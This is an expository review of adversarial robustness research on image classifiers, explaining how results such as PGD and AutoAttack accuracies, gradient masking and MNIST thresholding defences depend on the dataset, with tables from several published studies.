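# How findings about adversarial robustness depend on the dataset

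## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and the datasets used to study it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the classifier labels the original correctly. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. A network is robust to the extent that it resists such alterations. Several thousand papers discuss why networks are so easy to fool and how to train them to be more robust. Most of the experiments use a handful of public image collections, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

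Measured robustness can depend heavily on the dataset. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images instead of the originals. Under the strongest attack they tried, the MNIST network classified 89.3% of the test images correctly, even though the attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The CIFAR-10 network classified only 45.8% correctly, although the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), roughly a tenth as much.

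Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) observed in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the accuracy of the best standard classifiers of the time differed by no more than 3 percentage points between the two datasets. The networks of Mądry and colleagues differed more, with accuracies of 99.2% and 95.2% after ordinary training and 98.8% and 87.3% after adversarial training. This raises the question of which findings about adversarial examples apply to neural networks in general and which are specific to handwritten digits.

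### Perturbations and budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that fits most of the literature. Let a classifier g compute a score g_k(x) for each class k and choose the class with the highest score. Let x be an input with d values, each between 0 and 1, which g correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for g at x if

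$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

In words, the classifier gets z wrong, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid image. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the distance measure.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Most studies use ℓ∞.

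*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robustness, takes its values of ε from earlier papers, on the principle that no permitted change should alter the true class of an image. This principle does little more than set an upper limit on ε. Mądry and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ attacker with ε above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell the images apart. The customary ε for MNIST, 0.3, is more than half of that. Below the upper limit, the choice of ε is a convention that differs between datasets.

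Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the budget allows, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the model's accuracy under it, which gives an upper bound because a better attack might cause more errors. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to particular images can cause a misclassification, though this bound is often far below the true robust accuracy.

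### Adversarial training and the attacks that test it

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, (x, y) is an image and its label from the data distribution 𝒟, S is the set of changes within the budget, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the training program creates new attacks on each batch of images using the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

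Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the step goes outside the budget, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point. In training, they took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

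A network's measured robustness depends heavily on which of these attacks is used. The robust MNIST network had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD.

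PGD can also fail because it relies on the gradient. In some networks the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way, which makes the network look more robust than it is. This problem is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein find that one common cause is rounding. When a network gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had 79.67% accuracy under a PGD-type attack with that loss, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

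That full set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, and the tester doesn't have to choose any settings. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 of them. It is still a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026).

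Even the ranking of the four attacks depends on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 still classified 53.10% of images correctly under Square Attack, but only 44.28% under the better version of PGD. On the MNIST network from the same paper, Square Attack was the stronger of the two, with 88.56% accuracy against 90.57% for PGD. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the comparison. A likely reason is that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn thresholding filters, whose gradient is zero over much of their range. Someone who had worked only with MNIST might wrongly conclude that gradients are a poor guide for attacks on photographs too.

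AutoAttack lowers the two figures from 2017 only a little, to 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, so a weak attack on MNIST does not explain the gap. Better defences have not closed it either. The best MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested reached 93.96%, while the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the *VanillaBench* catalogue (Bunzel, 2026) reached 75.28%.

### The datasets

The table lists the datasets used in most of the experiments. The budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and are set more by convention than by the properties of the data.

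| Dataset | Content | Image size | Input values | Classes | Training images | Customary ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic distributions | Points drawn from a formula | None | Any number | Usually 2 | Unlimited | Set by the researcher |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.3, sometimes 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
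| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals, scenes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Broad groups of ImageNet classes | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 9 | About 258,000 | About 0.005 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | 4/255 |

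ImageNet photographs vary in size and are usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, though some models take larger crops. Common ℓ2 perturbation budgets are 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, which reduces the computation needed for experiments.

Unlike the other datasets, synthetic distributions are defined by a formula, so researchers know the best possible classifier and can prove things about it. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how data affects robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) found that most of the proofs use three families: the uniform distribution, where every point is equally likely; mixtures of Gaussians, where each class is a cloud around its own centre; and mixtures of Bernoulli distributions, where each coordinate takes one of two values.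 They also criticise these models for relying on assumptions that no real dataset meets.

### Why two datasets are hard to compare

Fashion-MNIST has the same image size, number of classes and number of training images as MNIST. Ding and colleagues ran the same experiments on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, their adversarially trained network reached a robust accuracy of 65.3%, while a network with ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 92.7%. The columns of the table therefore leave out something important to robustness. Fashion-MNIST images contain many shades of grey, while MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and clothes are also harder to tell apart than digits. This comparison alone cannot show which of these two differences matters.

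Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes many things at once, including the network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, they used a residual network, a much deeper design, in a version ten times wider than usual. They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set with random crops and flips. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much network size matters. After adversarial training, the narrow version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% standard and 43.7% robust accuracy, and the wide one reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Making the network ten times wider therefore raised robust accuracy by about 2 points, which is small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between the two datasets.

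The budgets also differ. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST attacker is nearly ten times stronger in absolute terms. It is also stronger relative to the class separation, which is the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports ℓ∞ separations within the training set of 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and, after excluding three faulty examples, 0.094 for SVHN. The budget is therefore about two fifths of the separation on MNIST and about one seventh on CIFAR-10, yet the MNIST network still does far better. The distance between the nearest pair is a crude summary of a dataset, but on these numbers it cannot explain why CIFAR-10 networks do worse.

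Image resolution complicates the comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If an attacker changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε times the square root of the number of values. That length is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and about 6.1 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The ImageNet budget is half as large in the ℓ∞ norm but permits a Euclidean change more than three times as large, because the image has 49 times as many values. Whether ImageNet has the gentler test therefore depends on the norm used.

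CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a cleaner pair, since they share image size, perturbation budget and number of training images (50,000). Croce and Hein tested networks that Rice and colleagues had trained on each. Robust accuracy was 53.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.95% on CIFAR-100. Standard accuracy also fell, from 85.34% to 53.83%, so part of the drop, but not all of it, reflects a harder task. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, 63% were still classified correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100. The two datasets still differ in both the number of classes and the number of training images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100.

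Findings also differ on how extra classes affect robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) suggests that a network that learns to tell dog breeds apart becomes more accurate, but that the same sensitivity may make it easier to fool with small changes. Xiong and colleagues, however, report work in which splitting a broad class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness, because the network can form a tighter representation of each group. The two claims could both be true if finer labels help during training and hurt at test time, but comparing whole datasets cannot settle that.

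MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same number of training images, but the number a network needs depends on the data, so fifty thousand images may be enough for one dataset and too few for another. Xiong and colleagues conclude that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, that the requirement grows with the number of input values, and that it is larger for Gaussian mixtures than for Bernoulli mixtures.

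Most of the papers in that survey examine a single property of the data, but the properties are hard to separate. For example, reducing the number of input values also leaves fewer features that distinguish the classes, which tends to bring the classes closer together. The most informative experiments change one property of a dataset and keep the others as constant as possible. The following sections discuss these differences between datasets one at a time, beginning with the pixel values of MNIST.

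## Near-binary pixels and the thresholding solution on MNIST

MNIST images are almost purely black and white, which largely explains why MNIST networks withstand a perturbation budget nearly ten times larger than the CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only 6% have a value between 0.2 and 0.8. That 6% is about 47 of the 784 pixels, mostly along the edges of the pen strokes. A defender can exploit this without any adversarial training by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to the classifier.

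### How rounding cancels an ℓ∞ attack

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, so that values below it become 0 and all others become 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. The attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 at most, which still rounds to 0. A white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7 at most, which still rounds to 1. In both cases the rounded pixel is the same as it was before the attack, so the change never reaches the classifier. The same holds for pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. A value of 0.15 can rise only to 0.45, and a value of 0.85 can fall only to 0.55. In general, an attacker can flip a pixel of value v only if

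$$|v - 0.5| \le \varepsilon.$$

At ε = 0.3, this condition holds for values between 0.2 and 0.8, which are the 6% that Tramèr and colleagues counted.

Without rounding, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 784 pixel values a little, and a network that sums weighted pixel values also sums these shifts, which can change its scores a lot. Rounding removes the small shifts. The attacker can still flip some pixels completely, but only the grey ones, and cannot choose where those are. The defence works until ε reaches 0.5, when every pixel can flip, and beyond that no classifier can succeed.

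Tramèr and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network without adversarial examples, rounded its inputs, and attacked it with an iterated form of FGSM that had full access to the network. Its accuracy was at least 88.6%, close to the 89.3% of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

That near-tie depends partly on the attack. The gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient needs a substitute for it. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) computed gradients as if the rounding step were not there, added attacks that use no gradients, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. At ε = 0.3, a network trained and tested on rounded images kept 64% accuracy, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88%, and an ordinary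 network had 0%. The rounded and adversarially trained networks had the same median distance to an adversarial example, 0.34, so they differ in how many images fail just inside the budget. Rounding alone seems to provide most, but not all, of the ℓ∞ robustness that adversarial training provides on MNIST.

### Adversarial training finds the same trick

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust MNIST network, which is small enough for a person to look through. Its first layer has 32 filters, each a small grid of weights that slides over the image. The network uses only 3 of them, and each of the 3 has a single non-zero weight. A filter like this cannot compare neighbouring pixels, as filters normally do, and only rescales each pixel separately. The layer then adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU, so a pixel of value v comes out as

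$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha v - \beta)$$

for some constants α and β. This is a thresholding filter. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a black pixel gives 0 even after an attacker has raised it to 0.3.

One such filter protects only the dark pixels. A white pixel gives 0.5 normally and 0.2 after an attacker lowers it to 0.7, so the change still reaches the later layers. Two filters with different cut-offs can protect both dark and white pixels, because later layers can subtract one output from the other. The difference ReLU(v − 0.4) − ReLU(v − 0.6) is 0 for every value below 0.4 and 0.2 for every value above 0.6, so it acts as a softened form of rounding. The trained network has three copies of the image with different cut-offs, so its later layers could compute a function like this.

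The network learned these features during training. Mądry and colleagues found them in two robust networks trained from different random starting weights, but not in a network with ordinary training. In the second layer, only the filters connected to the three thresholded copies mattered. In the last layer, the constants that raise or lower each digit's score varied widely between digits, in a similar pattern in both robust networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network learns to predict them less readily.

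The thresholding solution depends on the ℓ∞ norm as well as on the dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained the same architecture on MNIST against three kinds of attack. They found many single-weight filters after ℓ∞ training, but none after training against ℓ2 attacks or against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change across all pixels.

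One result seems to contradict the success of rounding. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had observed into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image. A likely reason is that a thresholding filter is weaker than rounding. Above its cut-off, the filter passes on every change at full strength and provides a usable gradient, so later layers must still learn not to rely on small differences there. Rounding removes all differences between values on the same side of the cut-off.

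Tramèr and colleagues ask why adversarial training needs so much effort to find a solution that a person can write in one line. The low-capacity networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did not find it and gave the same answer for every image, though ordinary training could make them accurate. The solution that larger networks find fits the training budget closely, and accuracy drops sharply soon after ε passes 0.3. Schott and colleagues note that moving the test budget from 0.3 to 0.35 would change which of their models ranks first.

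### Attacks that get past the cut-off

Rounding works because an ℓ∞ attacker cannot save up the budget for a few pixels, as an ℓ2 attacker can. Moving a pure black or pure white pixel to the cut-off takes a change of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared length of the perturbation. The number of pure pixels k that an ℓ2 attacker can push across is therefore given by

$$0.25\,k \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le 4\varepsilon^2.$$

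An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can push about 16 pure black or white pixels across a threshold of 0.5, or more pixels if it includes some grey ones, which need smaller changes. These pixels can be anywhere in the image, such as in the gap that separates a 4 from a 9. An ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.3 can have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, more than four times as much, but it cannot push any pure pixel across the threshold. An ℓ0 attack has an even easier task than the ℓ2 attack, because its budget limits only the number of pixels changed, not the size of each change.

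Schott and colleagues tested this on several models, using many attacks in each norm. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly under all of the attacks.

| Model | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with rounded inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
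| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounded inputs | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The network of Mądry and colleagues is the best model in the ℓ∞ column and the worst in the ℓ0 column. Changing 4 pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images, while fooling the ordinary network took 9. Under ℓ2 attacks, Mądry's network did worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The network with rounded inputs was slightly easier to fool with ℓ2 attacks than the ordinary network. A change of length 0.9 fooled it on half of the images, and a change of that length can move only three pure black or white pixels to the cut-off.

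Schott and colleagues' ABS (analysis by synthesis) model contains a separate generative model for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. To classify an image, it searches for the version of each digit that best reproduces the image and chooses the digit with the best fit. The two ABS rows nearly isolate the effect of rounding, because the models differ only in the rounding step and a small rescaling of the class scores. Rounding raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 80% to 39%. It removes many small changes, but it makes a few medium-sized changes more effective because it enlarges a shift of just over 0.5 into a full change from black to white.

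The accuracies for ABS deserve the most caution. Its structure makes gradients hard to compute, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may give it an unfair advantage. They could prove robustness only against ℓ2 changes with a mean length of 0.69 for the version without rounding, much smaller than the median length of 2.3 for successful attacks.

Rounding also fails against changes that no norm describes well. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20°, then ran the iterated FGSM attack. Their rounding model and the network of Mądry and colleagues both fell to 65% accuracy, although each had misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits before the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues also flipped 5 random pixels in each image, the accuracy of both models fell below 50%. Rotation probably turns some black and white pixels grey, which gives the attacker more pixels to flip, though it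 may also bring the digit closer to another class. The two models failed to almost the same extent, which fits the idea that the network had learned something close to rounding through adversarial training.

### Masked gradients

Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network also resisted ℓ2 attacks, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's decisions but not its gradients, and fooled the network on half of the images with changes of length 1.4 or less. Their gradient-based ℓ2 attack needed 4.8. The thresholding filters may explain the difference. A thresholding filter gives a constant output below its cut-off, so the gradient for a black pixel is zero and doesn't show the effect of raising the pixel past the cut-off. This matters little for an ℓ∞ attack, which cannot raise the pixel that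 far anyway, but it makes a gradient-based ℓ2 attack miss the most effective changes.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that gradient masking can mislead training as well as evaluation. The paper trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, separately and together. The ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, but it was not more robust. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, it kept 12.1% accuracy, compared with 12.4% for an ordinary network and 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained network. A low training loss under PGD can therefore mean either that a network resists the attack or that it hides the useful gradients.

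Networks trained on all three attacks together still learned thresholding against the ℓ∞ attacks and masked their gradients for the other two. Mądry and colleagues had argued that robustness to PGD brings robustness to every attack that relies on gradients. Even if that is true, the MNIST results show that it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that don't. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using certified defences, both of which are computationally demanding.

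Maini and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their results can help show whether the masking also occurs on photographs. The table shows the accuracy of their ℓ∞-trained networks under attacks in other norms. The ℓ2 budgets were 2 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and the ℓ1 budgets were 10 on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the ℓ∞-trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
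|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, gradient-based (PGD) | 68.8% | 59.0% |
| ℓ2, gradient-free (Boundary Attack) | 18.2% | 65.5% |
| ℓ1, gradient-based (PGD) | 61.8% | 16.5% |
| ℓ1, gradient-free (Pointwise Attack) | 5.3% | 49.6% |

The gradient-free attacks were far stronger than PGD in both norms on MNIST, but PGD was stronger in both on CIFAR-10. Testing an ℓ∞-trained network only with PGD would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness on MNIST but estimate it fairly accurately on CIFAR-10. Masking can also occur on CIFAR-10, though. The CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1 attacks had 69.1% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack.

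Training against ℓ∞ attacks also protected less against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Against all the ℓ2 attacks combined, the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept 13.6% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained one 69.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.3% and 61.6%, so ℓ∞ training protected nearly as well as ℓ2 training. However, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 16.0% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple statistical model, robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another to some extent, and they find such trade-offs on both datasets. The near-total loss of ℓ2 robustness may still be peculiar to MNIST.

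It is less certain that thresholding filters cause the gradient masking. Maini and colleagues found that the presence of these filters correlated strongly with weakness against gradient-free attacks. They also proposed a training method, multi steepest descent, that tries a step in each of the three norms at each stage of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Networks trained this way could be tuned to have fewer thresholding filters, and the tuned networks did better against gradient-free attacks. The best of them kept 58.4% accuracy against all three kinds of attack, compared with 42.1% for the best simpler method. But Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters and either gradient masking or final performance. Some networks with more of these filters resisted gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer.

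This does not rule thresholding out as the cause. Three such filters were enough for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so the number of filters probably matters less than how heavily the later layers depend on them, which a count of first-layer filters does not measure. But the evidence so far is a correlation among networks that also differ in other ways, so inspecting the first layer is not a reliable test for masking.

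### Digits that look the same after rounding

A model that ignores changes to an image will also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built pairs of images that a person reads as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding at 0.5, so a rounding model must give both the same label. They also attacked real models by moving test images towards a training image of another digit, and asked forty people to judge the results. The attack changed the digit that people saw in 21% of cases when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 (ℓ∞), and in 55% when only a limited number of pixels could change (ℓ0), typically about 25. On the successful ℓ∞ changes, the ℓ∞-trained network, the rounded ABS model and the ordinary network all kept the old label every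 time, so this result does not show that robust training made matters worse. The ℓ0 results are more suggestive but mixed. The ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of these images, the rounded ABS model on 47%, and a defence designed for ℓ0 attacks on 38%, but ABS without rounding agreed on 58%. The study does cast doubt on the customary MNIST budget of 0.3, which is supposed to leave the true label unchanged, because a network that never changes its answer within that budget is wrong whenever the label does change.

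### Why photographs have no such cut-off

Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple procedure for ImageNet, and they suggest this may explain why robustness to attackers with full access is so hard to achieve there. The difficulty is not that photographs have too many values close to a cut-off. If, as a rough approximation, the values in a colour photograph were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them would lie within 8/255 of a cut-off of 0.5, the same share as on MNIST. Those are the only values that an attacker with the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 could push across it.

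Rounding pixel values removes almost no information from MNIST, because the shape of a digit is already in black and white. In the experiments of Schott and colleagues, the network with rounded inputs lost only 0.6 points of standard accuracy. Rounding a photograph to two values per colour channel, however, removes its shading and nearly all its colours, which help to distinguish a cat from a dog or a bird from the sky behind it.

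Rounding to more levels keeps more of the picture's detail but puts more pixel values within an attacker's reach. With eight evenly spaced levels there are seven cut-offs, and under the same assumption about 44% of the values lie close enough to one for an attacker to push them across. A value that crosses moves by a whole level, about 0.14, which is more than four times the attacker's budget, so rounding would enlarge many of the changes it was meant to remove. A cut-off protects a pixel only if the pixel's value is further from it than the budget. MNIST images have a wide, nearly empty range in the middle where a cut-off can go, but most photographs have no such gap.

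The other successes on MNIST also depend partly on features that photographs lack. Jacobsen and colleagues note that MNIST has well-separated classes as well as nearly binary pixels, and they suspect that some defences with very high ℓ0 and ℓ∞ robustness are overfitted to these properties. ABS resisted ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks on MNIST far better than adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks did, but in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it reached only 54% accuracy even without an attack. Pushing the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1, while keeping the objects recognisable, tests more directly how much the pixel values matter.

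## Changing the pixel statistics while keeping the task the same

Ding and colleagues pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1, and smoothed MNIST digits so that more of the pixels turned grey. Each altered dataset kept its original labels, and a person could still recognise the objects and digits. For every version, they trained new networks and attacked them on test images altered in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed over most of the range, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43% to almost 80%.

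### Why an altered dataset can keep its accuracy and lose its robustness

Suppose we alter every image by a rule T that never turns two different images into the same one. A classifier can reverse T and then apply the best classifier for the original images, so the lowest possible standard error (the Bayes error) stays the same. The robust error can change, because the attacker acts on the altered images, and T may have moved them closer to or further from the boundary between two classes.

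Ding and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly over the unit cube [0, 1]^d. A point belongs to class 1 if its first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and to class 0 otherwise. An ℓ∞ attacker can move that coordinate by at most ε, so only points within ε of the boundary are vulnerable. These points make up a fraction 2ε of the cube, which is 6.3% at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

Now let a point belong to class 1 if the sum of all its coordinates exceeds d/2. The boundary runs diagonally through the cube and still splits it in half, and a one-to-one rule can turn the old arrangement into this one. The best classifier still makes no errors on unmodified points, but its robust error now satisfies

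$$RR^* \ge 1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 8/255, this gives a share of vulnerable points of at least 91.7%. The attacker can move every coordinate in the same direction, which shifts the sum by up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. The sum for a typical point is only about 16 from d/2, so the true share is practically 100%.

This is the robust error of the classifier with the best standard accuracy. A classifier that gave every point the same label would have a robust error of 50%, because it would be wrong on half of the points and no attack could increase its error. The example therefore shows how little robustness a classifier with perfect standard accuracy can have, but it is weaker evidence about the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach.

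Ding and colleagues prove that if data from ten equally common classes is spread evenly over the cube, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool any perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of the points. Much greater robustness is possible on binarized MNIST, a copy of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. They trained a small network on it using Wong and Kolter's method for provable robustness, and reached a provable robust error of 3.00% with a standard accuracy of 97.65%. On the original MNIST, the lowest provable robust error they reached with the same method was 37.70%.

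The rounding happens before the attack here, so the attacker can still raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, and the network has to learn to ignore the change. A proof covers every attack within the budget, so gradient masking cannot explain the 3.00%. The 37.70% is harder to interpret because certified bounds are often loose. The gap was much smaller under PGD: adversarially trained networks kept 98.1% accuracy on binarized MNIST and 95.1% on the original.

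### Greyer digits and starker photographs

Ding and colleagues smoothed MNIST images by replacing each pixel with the average of a small square of pixels around it wherever that average was brighter. The strokes stay white but gain a grey halo, which is wider for larger squares. Ordinary networks had 99.0% to 99.3% accuracy on the original digits and on every smoothed version. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.3 fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 91.3% with squares 3 pixels wide, 89.6% with 5 and 83.1% with 8.

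The thresholding explanation in the previous section predicts this drop, because the halo puts more pixels close enough to a cut-off for the attacker to push them across it. But smoothing also thickens the strokes and fills in small gaps, so part of the drop may come from the digits looking more alike.

For CIFAR-10, the transformation has a single setting p, the saturation level, and changes each value x separately:

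$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At level p = 2, the image stays the same. Higher levels push values away from 0.5, and lower levels pull them towards it. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16, but 0.52 at level 1. At an infinite level, every value becomes 0 or 1. The networks in the table are all the same size, and the attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images on which the attack could not change the network's prediction, whether or not it was correct.

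| Saturation level | Ordinary training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Answer unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
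| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

The paper's text gives a robust accuracy of 79.7% at level 16 and a standard accuracy of 80.0% for the same network, but its full table lists these values for an infinite level. This discrepancy is too small to matter. By level 16, robust accuracy had risen by 36 points, while the standard accuracy of ordinary networks had fallen by 2.

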